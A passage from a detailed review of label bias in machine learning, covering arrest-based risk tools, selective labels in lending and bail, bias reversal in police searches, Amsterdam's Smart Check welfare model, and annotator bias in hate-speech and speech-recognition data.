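| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

The rates are similar for murder and rape, but they differ considerably for robbery and assault, in the opposite direction from drug offences. In these data, hidden reoffending is more common among Black robbers than white robbers. A sensitivity analysis for a tool that predicts robbery arrests would therefore need to put the additional hidden reoffenders in the Black group, which would reverse the direction of the results for COMPAS.

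Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, the figures were 57% and 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so statewide arrest rates show a large racial gap. A tool trained on statewide rearrests would tend to underestimate the risk of assault in Memphis for offenders of both races.

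Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, especially the less serious ones, and most violent crime involves an offender and victim of the same race. Alternatively, residents who distrust the police, often because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The data do not show which explanation is right, and different recording practices could explain some of the variation.

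Their data have serious gaps. They include only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Some police agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The records also count most Hispanic people as white. When the researchers used regression to control for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. In an earlier study the researchers cite, Lantz and Wenger looked at crimes that Black and white people committed together and found that the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested. That comparison holds the crime constant, but such partnerships may be unusual in other ways.

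Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, arguing that police arrest Black people disproportionately for violent crimes too. They cite a meta-analysis in which Black suspects were consistently more likely to be arrested, and research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after controlling for conditions such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. But those controls help explain why offending rates differ, while the accuracy of the label depends on whether arrests match the offences people committed, whatever the causes. The victim surveys are more direct evidence on that point.

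They also compared otherwise similar Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data and found that recorded recidivism was 12 to 19 percentage points higher among Black defendants, depending on the method. They consider this a strong indication of bias in arrests, partly because another study found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. The comparison does not establish bias in arrests, because the outcome is still rearrest. Either a difference in policing or a difference in offending that the other variables miss would produce the same gap.

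Arrests for violent crime are therefore probably a better label than arrests for any crime if the concern is that police exaggerate Black offending, but they are still biased. The error differs by offence and by city, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average that looks equal across races.

### A newer estimate, using surveys

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the size of the problem. They studied four tools in current use, including the Public Safety Assessment's scores for new arrests and new violent arrests. They started with the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, and calculated each person's scores from the tools' published formulas. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex, with similar ages and arrest records. Black people's scores were higher by only 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

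This comparison assumes that similar arrest records mean similar offending. To drop that assumption, the researchers estimated offences that had not led to an arrest, using

offences = arrests / arrest rate.

For example, if police make 100 arrests in a group where 5% of offences lead to an arrest, the group has committed about 2,000 offences. The arrest rates came from two national surveys. In one, people report their own drug use and drunk driving, and in the other, victims report property crimes, assaults, robberies and sex offences. The researchers made separate estimates by offence, age, sex and race, and distributed the offences that had not led to an arrest among the people in the Texas records.

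Among people matched on these partly simulated crime records, the gap between Black and white people's scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. People who are more likely to be arrested for each offence build up longer arrest records from the same behaviour, and the tools treat a longer record as a sign of higher risk. Using arrests in place of crimes therefore distorts both the tools' main input and their label.

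The estimate depends on the accuracy of the arrest rates behind it, and national surveys may not describe one Texas county accurately. The simulation cannot show which individuals committed the missing offences, and it combines offences for which the disparities may run in opposite directions. Still, it shows why comparing people with the same arrest record is weak evidence of fairness. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the same weakness in current practice, where people often call a tool objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. One of its examples is OGRS, a British tool that Zilka and colleagues studied in an earlier version.

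### When an extra detail makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information can make a prediction worse when the label is a proxy, contrary to what developers usually assume. Its main example of such information is neighbourhood.

Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives and one in 20 where the second lives. The first person has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 40. Now suppose the average person in the data commits 20, and everyone's number of offences moves halfway towards that average in the next period. The first person commits 15 offences and gets about 3 arrests, while the second commits 30 and gets about 1.5.

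A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score. If the developer adds neighbourhood, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first person and raises that person's score. This improves the prediction of arrests (Y) but worsens the prediction of crimes (Y*), because the first person will commit half as many crimes as the second.

The general rule compares two correlations among people who are alike in the model's other inputs. Let X be those inputs and Z the detail that a developer is thinking of adding. If Z is correlated with Y in one direction and with Y* in the other, given X, then leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y*. (This version of the rule requires the prediction to be linear in Z.) To see why, write Ŷ<sub>X</sub> for the prediction of Y without Z and Ŷ<sub>X,Z</sub> for the prediction with it. Adding Z changes the average squared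 error, measured against Y*, by

E[Var(Ŷ<sub>X,Z</sub> | X)] − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ<sub>X,Z</sub>, Y* | X)].

The first term measures how much Z moves the predictions among otherwise similar people, and it is never negative. The second term reduces the error only if Z moves the predictions in the same direction as Y*. If Z moves them the other way, both terms increase the error. Even when the direction is right, adding Z can increase the error if Z is too weakly related to Y*. In the linear case, adding Z reduces the error only if its average covariance with Y*, given X, is more than half its covariance with Y. If Y differs from Y* only by independent random error, the usual advice that more information does no harm still holds.

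Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the neighbourhood example on 25,918 people whom police in a large American county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated it with the formula

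log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise. They varied ρ, which sets how neighbourhood relates to reoffending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. When ρ was negative, as in the example of the two people, the model without neighbourhood ranked reoffenders better. When ρ was sufficiently positive, the other model did. The test shows what follows from each assumption about ρ, but it can't show which assumption is true.

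Their second test used a recorded measure much closer to Y*. It examined the health care remedy mentioned earlier, which leaves demographics and past spending out of a model trained on cost. On a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues, this cut the inputs from 150 to 128. At every program size tested, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year and enrolled more Black patients.

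A developer of a criminal risk tool has no true count of crimes to check arrests against, so the decision to leave out neighbourhood depends on outside evidence about policing. Such evidence exists for a few offences, including speeding. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study by Cai and others that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers actually sped. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for differences in speeding.

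## What if outcomes are known only for the people someone selected?

A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail until trial cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have turned up. Records of missed court dates therefore cover only the people whom judges released. Similarly, an employer sees how well applicants work only if it hires them, a hospital has test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, and a welfare office finds errors only in the applications it investigates. Such outcomes are selective labels, a term that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Unlike an arrest, which is a distorted measure of crime, a selective label can be accurate for everyone who has one, but those people are unrepresentative of the whole group.

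### Why good test results don't carry over

Suppose 200 defendants have identical court files. Half come to the hearing with relatives who promise to get them to trial. The judge sees this, but it isn't recorded in the files. If released, 20% of the defendants with relatives would miss court, as would 60% of the others. The judge releases only the 100 with relatives, and 20 of them miss court.

A model trained on these records gives everyone with this file a 20% risk. Testing it on held-out cases gives the same figure, because the same judge chose those people too. But if the court released all 200 on the model's advice, 80 of them (40%) would miss court. If the judge had used only details in the file, the people released would have been typical of everyone with the same file, and the 20% would have applied to all 200.

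D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved someone the model would have refused, but there were no such records when an officer refused someone the model would have approved, because the company never made the loan.

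Suppose a model would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. Officers approved 400 of those 600, of whom 380 repaid and 20 defaulted. Nobody knows what the other 200 would have done. The default rate among the model's 600 borrowers could be anywhere from 3%, if all 200 would have repaid, to 37%, if all 200 would have defaulted. The missing outcomes also make it easier to overlook the mistake of refusing someone who would have repaid. That mistake mainly hurts the applicant and isn't recorded, whereas a default costs the lender money and appears in its accounts.

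### What lenient decision-makers reveal

Some judges release more people than others. If a court assigns cases at random, different judges get similar groups of defendants on average, so a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these outcomes in a method called contraction.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 of them miss court. An analyst has the model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain as well. The remaining 70 all have recorded outcomes. If 8 of them missed court, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

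The method gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained, and it assumes the model would have detained them too. It cannot test a model that would release more than 90 people. It also fails if the court sends harder cases to particular judges.

D'Amour explains how a newer method, from Ben-Michael and colleagues, extracts more information from such data by combining the records of strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose the lender randomly sends another 1,000 applicants to a more permissive team, and the model would again approve 600. The permissive team approves 450 of those 600, of whom 360 repay and 90 default. Because the applicants were assigned randomly, the two sets of 600 differ only by chance. The strict team's records show that at least 380 out of 600 would repay, and the permissive team's show that at least 90 would default. The model's default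 rate is therefore between 15% and 37%, compared with 15% to 40% using the permissive team's records alone.

A lender can get an exact answer by comparing two groups of officers, such as those with and without AI advice, instead of comparing officers with a model acting alone. Randomly assigning applicants gives both groups the same number who would repay. If one group approves 20 more people who repay, it must also have wrongly refused 20 fewer.

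### How prejudiced searches can favour their targets

"Bias in, bias out" is a common saying about machine learning. Rambachan and Roth tested it in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), using a mathematical model of police searches in which officers' prejudice affects only who gets a label.

An officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband. The officer uses details that are later recorded, such as age and location, and details that aren't, such as nervous behaviour. The officer searches a white pedestrian if the estimated chance is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ. τ measures prejudice, because it is how much less suspicion the officer needs to search a Black pedestrian. A developer then trains a model on the searches to predict whether a person is carrying contraband.

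In a hypothetical example, 300 white and 300 Black pedestrians have the same recorded details. Based on behaviour that only the officer sees, 100 people in each group have a 10% chance, 100 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 50% chance, so the true rate is 30% in both groups. Officers search white pedestrians only if the chance is 40% or higher, while the threshold for Black pedestrians depends on the officers' prejudice.

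| Group and search threshold | People searched | Searches that find contraband | Share of the 300 searched | Share of the 300 both searched and found with contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 40% | 100 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Black, 40% (no prejudice) | 100 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Black, 20% | 200 | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| Black, 0% (search everyone) | 300 | 30% | 100% | 30% |

As the officers become more prejudiced, they search more Black pedestrians who gave them little reason for suspicion, so a smaller share of their searches of Black pedestrians finds anything. A model trained on the results then predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians. With a threshold of 20%, it predicts 40% for a Black pedestrian and 50% for a white one, so an automated rule that searches the people with the highest predicted risk would search white pedestrians first. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

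Their proof follows the same reasoning. Let μ be the true rate among people of race r with recorded details x, and let U be the amount by which the unrecorded details raise or lower a person's chance. For Black pedestrians,

E[Y | x, r, searched] = μ + E[U | U ≥ c − τ − μ].

Raising τ lowers the cutoff for U. This adds people with lower values of U, so the average on the right falls or stays the same. In the example, μ is 30% and U is −20, 0 or +20 percentage points. Moving the threshold from 40% to 20% adds the people at 0, so the average of U falls from 20 points to 10.

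Hiring works the same way, although prejudice there produces fewer labels instead of more. A manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only exceptional ones. A model trained on employees' performance then predicts that Black applicants in general will do well and recommends more of them. Its predictions become less accurate as the manager becomes more prejudiced, but the error helps the group the manager disfavoured. Conversely, if an employer lowered its standard for a group to help it, the model could underrate the group's later applicants.

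### When the model inherits the prejudice

The last two columns of the table show that prejudice also raises the prediction for Black pedestrians under two other labels. If the developer trains the model to predict whether officers searched someone, the prediction rises from 33% to 67% or 100%. A firm uses this kind of label when it trains software on its recruiters' past choices. If the developer instead keeps everyone in the data and records unsearched people as carrying nothing, the prediction rises from 17% to 27% or 30%.

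In the last row, every label for Black pedestrians is correct, because officers searched them all. The model still treats the groups unequally, because the records miss 40 of the 90 white pedestrians carrying contraband.

Rambachan and Roth checked all three versions with data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police made more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only stops that led to a search and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model, to mimic details that go unrecorded. They simulated different levels of prejudice by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on finds placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, and the other two models placed more. This confirms the mechanism works with realistic data, but it doesn't show how prejudiced the officers were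 or whether a model trained on the unaltered records would be fair.

Bias reversal also needs several conditions to hold.

- Officers must use information that the records lack. Otherwise the people they search are typical of others with the same details, and changing the threshold doesn't change the prediction.
- Prejudice must act as a lower threshold. Rambachan and Roth allow for random errors in officers' judgement, but warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may have other effects.
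- Officers must record the results honestly. Planting drugs on Black pedestrians, or ignoring drugs found on white ones, would bias the labels themselves.
- The model must know each person's race or be able to infer it closely from other details. If it can't, the effect may run the other way.

Even then, a model trained on prejudiced officers' searches is only more favourable to Black pedestrians than one trained on unprejudiced officers' searches, and it could still be unfair to them. So the saying is reliable when prejudice changes what the label records, but not when it changes only who has a label.

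### A fairness adjustment on selected data

A developer who knows about past prejudice might adjust the model to treat the groups equally. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that this can fail if the developer checks the adjustment only on the people who were selected.

Suppose two groups of loan applicants each contain 400 people who would repay, 100 each at credit scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90. In the past, the bank approved everyone in group A who scored at least 60 but required at least 80 from group B. Its records therefore include all 400 of these people from group A but only the 200 with the highest scores from group B.

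The developer sets thresholds of 80 for A and 90 for B so that the new system approves half of each group's good borrowers in the records. When the bank applies these thresholds to everyone, it approves 200 of A's 400 good borrowers but only 100 of B's 400. The test on past borrowers shows a true positive rate of 50% for both groups, while the real rates are 50% for A and 25% for B.

A single threshold of 80 would have approved 200 good borrowers from each group. But in the bank's records, it would have appeared to approve 50% of A's good borrowers and 100% of B's, so an auditor would have objected that it favoured B.

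Kallus and Zhou prove that an adjustment of this kind always leaves the disadvantaged group worse off, or at best equal, when the records understate the scores of good applicants in one group and overstate them in the other. They also give weaker conditions, because a bank that lends sensibly will approve better-than-average applicants from both groups. These conditions depend on how much more selective the bank was with one group than with the other.

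They applied the idea to the New York searches by training a model to predict who was not carrying a weapon. They set thresholds so that, among people police had stopped, the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then used census data to estimate what would happen across the whole city.

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the whole city |
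|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city-wide figures depend on the assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped and the people they didn't stop are similar in every other respect that the model uses. This is not quite true if officers picked out suspicious-looking people, as they presumably tried to.

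This seems to contradict bias reversal, even though the data come from the same program. But the researchers make different assumptions about the officers. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depended only on recorded details, so each person's risk score is correct and only the thresholds are wrong. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers also used unrecorded details, which makes the scores wrong, and they add no fairness adjustment. Both effects could occur in the same city, and an analyst cannot easily measure their relative size because it depends on the unrecorded details.

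Each year's approvals also supply the next year's labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proves that naive ways of filling in the missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness over time. It proposes estimating the true unfairness from two parts, the unfairness in the observed data and the error from predicting the missing labels.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

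Developers of medical AI often label patients without a test result as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the effect of this practice when doctors test some groups less than others at the same level of risk. When doctors test a group less, the records list more of its sick members as healthy.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 in each group have an infection. Doctors test 400 patients from group A and find 80 of the infections. They test only 200 from group B and find 50.

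| How the developer treats untested patients | Infection rate, group A | Infection rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as healthy | 8% | 5% |
| Leaves them out | 20% | 25% |
| (True rate) | 10% | 10% |

Counting untested patients as healthy makes group B look safer, which is the same inherited bias as in the police example. Here, though, the harm falls on the group selected less often, because a test usually benefits the person, while a search is a burden. If doctors follow the model, they will test group B even less, and the next set of records will miss more of its infections.

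Leaving out untested patients reverses the bias. Doctors tested only those people in group B who looked very ill, so the tested patients make the whole group look riskier than it is. This might get group B more tests, but the estimated risks for both groups are far too high for ordinary patients. So the same hospital records can make either group look less healthy, depending on a choice about untested patients that a developer may make while cleaning the data.

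As with the hiring files, the records alone can't show whether the difference between the groups is real. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) concludes that studying biased diagnosis may require a carefully planned experiment. Sometimes another recorded health outcome can help. If untested patients from group B later came back with severe infections more often than those from group A, that would suggest doctors had missed more infections in group B.

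### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare benefits and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations, have more of them find errors, and avoid the discrimination that had discredited earlier Dutch systems. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

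The labels came from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. They were selective labels, because someone had already decided to investigate each person. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 details, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age.

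The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share" across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. This measure suits selective labels because it needs investigation results only for the people the model flagged. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order, and for those the city had only its caseworkers' opinion.

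To test the model, investigators re-examined applications from 2021 and 2022 that it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city then reweighted the training cases, a kind of correction explained in a later section. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to Western applicants with the same label, and did the opposite for people labelled as not worth investigating. In mid-2023 it ran the reweighted model on almost 1,600 live applications.

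| Process | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. Its errors were in the opposite direction to the caseworkers', as bias reversal would be expected to produce. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to investigators on weaker suspicion, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would have rated both groups as lower risk. But the same nationality pattern would appear if investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, and it isn't possible to tell the two explanations apart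 from the published figures.

The finding of bias also depended on how bias was measured. Among the applicants the first model flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation. By this measure the model was already harsher on Dutch applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. Reweighting also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis.

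In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. It is harder to explain why the bias changed direction, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of the applicants, as the first model did, and half of the applicants were women, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

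The city stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use, but it still includes the city's conclusion from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

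### Investigating people at random

A welfare office could avoid selective labels by investigating a random sample of applications. It would then learn the outcomes for some people whom neither a caseworker nor a model suspected. Because selection wouldn't depend on anything about the applicants, recorded or unrecorded, the results would apply to all of them, apart from sampling error.

Amsterdam once had something close to this. Until 2007, its policy was to visit every applicant's home, which would have produced a result for everyone but involved the intrusion that Smart Check was meant to reduce. In the tests of Smart Check, investigators re-examined the applications the model had flagged rather than a random selection, so the city could learn of errors the model missed only if a caseworker happened to catch them.

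Measuring how common errors are takes many random investigations when they are rare. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that opposed Smart Check, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, finding 100 fraudulent applications in one group would take about 3,300 random investigations, almost as many as the city used to train the model. Investigating 400 people from each of two groups would turn up about 12 cases in each, too few to detect any but a very large difference between the groups. Nearly all the people investigated would be honest applicants waiting for money.

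In medicine, a survey like the one in the earlier diabetes example can offer everyone a blood test, which bothers people less than a home visit. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but when they randomly assign cases to lenient and strict judges, researchers get some of the same information.

A lottery would also leave the labels dependent on the investigators' judgement. If they are quicker to treat an unexplained bank deposit as fraud when the applicant is foreign, they will do so in randomly chosen cases too. The office could have a second investigator review the documents with names and nationalities removed, but this would not work for what the first investigator saw during a home visit.

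## What if the correct answers come from annotators who share a stereotype or disagree?

A welfare investigator often decides a case alone, but developers who need labels for text, images or speech usually hire several people to label each item, which should make one person's prejudice matter less. They write instructions, recruit annotators (often through a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk), show each item to perhaps three or five of them, and keep the majority answer. They then report how often the annotators agreed, as evidence that the labels are reliable.

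The raw agreement rate can be high by luck. Two annotators who each call 90% of comments harmless at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale, but it can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

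### Why prejudiced annotators agree

Suppose a platform has 100 comments, 50 in a minority dialect and 50 in standard English. In each half, 10 comments break the platform's written policy on offensive language. Two careful annotators each miss five offensive comments and flag five harmless ones, but they never get the same comment wrong. Two prejudiced annotators find all 20 offensive comments, but they both also flag the same 20 harmless comments in dialect. Each of them also flags two harmless comments that the other does not.

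| Annotators | Correct labels, each annotator | Agreement | κ | Wrong labels after a majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 80% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Prejudiced | 78% | 96% | 0.92 | 20 |

The last column adds a third annotator of the same type, who makes mistakes on different comments from the others. As with the assessors at St George's, combining several people's judgements removes their individual mistakes but keeps the prejudice they share. An evaluator who chose between the two teams by κ would pick the prejudiced one, and half of the 40 harmless dialect comments would then count as offensive.

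### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train detectors of abusive language. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

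They then trained a classifier on each collection. The results for the smaller one show how little accuracy can reveal.

| Test tweets, smaller collection | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, although it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive ones as offensive. Both can be true only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive, which left few inoffensive tweets for the classifier to get wrong. The false positive rates were also calculated by treating the annotators' labels as correct.

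The correlations alone don't show that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from an online list of hate speech, so its tweets are not typical of either dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the information given to annotators. A separate group of crowd workers judged the same 1,351 tweets in each condition, with five judgements per tweet. The percentages below are for the tweets in African American English.

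| What annotators were told | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the top row are statistically clear except the effect of dialect on whether annotators were offended themselves. So some of the "offensive" labels depended on what annotators assumed about the speaker. Across the experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone (κ = 0.48), but this dependence can't be detected from the agreement rate.

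The experiment doesn't prove that the lower rates are correct. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues note that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently once someone mentions race. But the pattern in the classifiers extended beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to call African American English abusive much more often than standard English.

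According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. The 2021 study also found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave anti-Black language scores that were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on that scale.

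### Labels from the people concerned

More recent studies have changed who supplies the labels. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. Judged against these labels, the popular program SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy tweets that expressed none, compared with 25% for other tweets. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, missed joy four times as often in the dialect-heavy tweets.

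The four best programs mostly agreed more with annotators who don't speak the dialect than with those who do. The African American annotators marked more anger overall, but the non-speakers' labels and the programs' predictions were more closely tied to profanity in the tweets. Language models now serve as annotators too, and all 19 tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated text in this dialect as less professional.

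The 60% figure relies on labels from few annotators. One or two people labelled each dialect-heavy tweet, while other tweets had more than three annotators on average. Random labelling mistakes make a good program's false positive rate look worse, so part of the gap could come from having fewer annotators. The African American annotators agreed with each other about anger more (κ = 0.71) than the outsiders did (0.50). Agreement doesn't make them right, as the invented example shows, but people who speak a dialect are better placed to know what its speakers mean.

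Outsiders can also miss harm. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group, and the two sets of annotators reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A correction that made all outsiders' labels more lenient would therefore make the labels for posts about Asian people worse. (The posts came from a language model, so the rates may differ for posts that people write.)

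### A gap that the transcribers created

In speech recognition, the reference label is a human transcript of what somebody said. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, used such transcripts to test software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 Indian students, all of whom spoke English as a second language. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

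where S, D and I count the words that the software substituted, deleted or inserted compared with the transcript, and N is the number of words in the transcript.

On the raw transcripts, the software seemed to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones. The transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. Suppose a student says "he go to the school yesterday" and the transcriber writes "he went to school yesterday". Software that captures every word correctly is then scored as making one substitution and one insertion against a five-word transcript, an error rate of 40%.

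The research team restored the students' actual words, then listened to the recordings again to add filler words and half-finished words. The error rate fell for rural students only, and the gap disappeared. A company that trusted the first audit might have retrained its software to tidy up rural speakers' grammar, which would have improved its score and made its transcripts less faithful.

The same team cleaned the transcripts and ran the audit, so the result would be stronger if reviewers who didn't know where each student came from had done the cleaning. The result also doesn't show that other gaps are spurious. Mishra and Gorana had set out to repeat an American study in which five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. To find out whether transcription explains any of that gap, someone would have to check those transcripts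 against the recordings.

### Guessing income from a face

Recruiting diverse annotators, a common remedy for label bias, works poorly if annotators from every group hold the same stereotype. For *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (2024), Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues recruited 98 people, balanced across seven ethnicities and both sexes, to estimate income from photographs of faces. Each person rated 14 faces on a slider from "low" to "high".

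The estimates depended more on the pictured person than on the annotator. The effect size (partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.27 for the pictured person's ethnicity, 0.17 for their sex, and 0.14 for the annotator's ethnicity. The annotator's sex made no clear difference. The study found no clear evidence that annotators of different ethnicities ranked the pictured groups differently, but with only 14 annotators per ethnicity, it could have missed a modest effect. If annotators do share a ranking, averaging the estimates of a balanced team would preserve it.

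The estimates also correlated with how competent the person seemed (r = 0.53) and, much more weakly, with how warm they seemed (r = 0.21). The correlation with perceived status was 0.78, which is hardly surprising because status and income are such similar ideas.

It is less certain whether the estimates were wrong. The people in the photographs had reported their incomes, but the published analysis compares the estimates only with each other. The photographs showed only eight people from each ethnicity, so some of the difference between groups could reflect what those particular people earned. The student dataset described earlier, in which participants predicted grades, avoids this problem because it includes the exam results.

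In a second study, 210 people drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes. Accuracy again varied with the annotator's ethnicity, although stereotypes seem unlikely to affect where someone draws a box around a car. Haliburton and colleagues don't know the cause, and they warn against concluding that some groups are better annotators in general. They also point out that if one group labels the training images and another labels the test images, a model can look less accurate than it is.

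### Asking about features or asking about the rule

The wording of the question can change the labels even when the annotators come from the same pool. A landlord who wants software to enforce a pet policy might try to keep annotators' opinions out by asking them only factual questions, such as whether a dog is large, and having the software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this approach in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), using invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments.

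Each rule prohibited three features. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator reported any of the three. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each condition.

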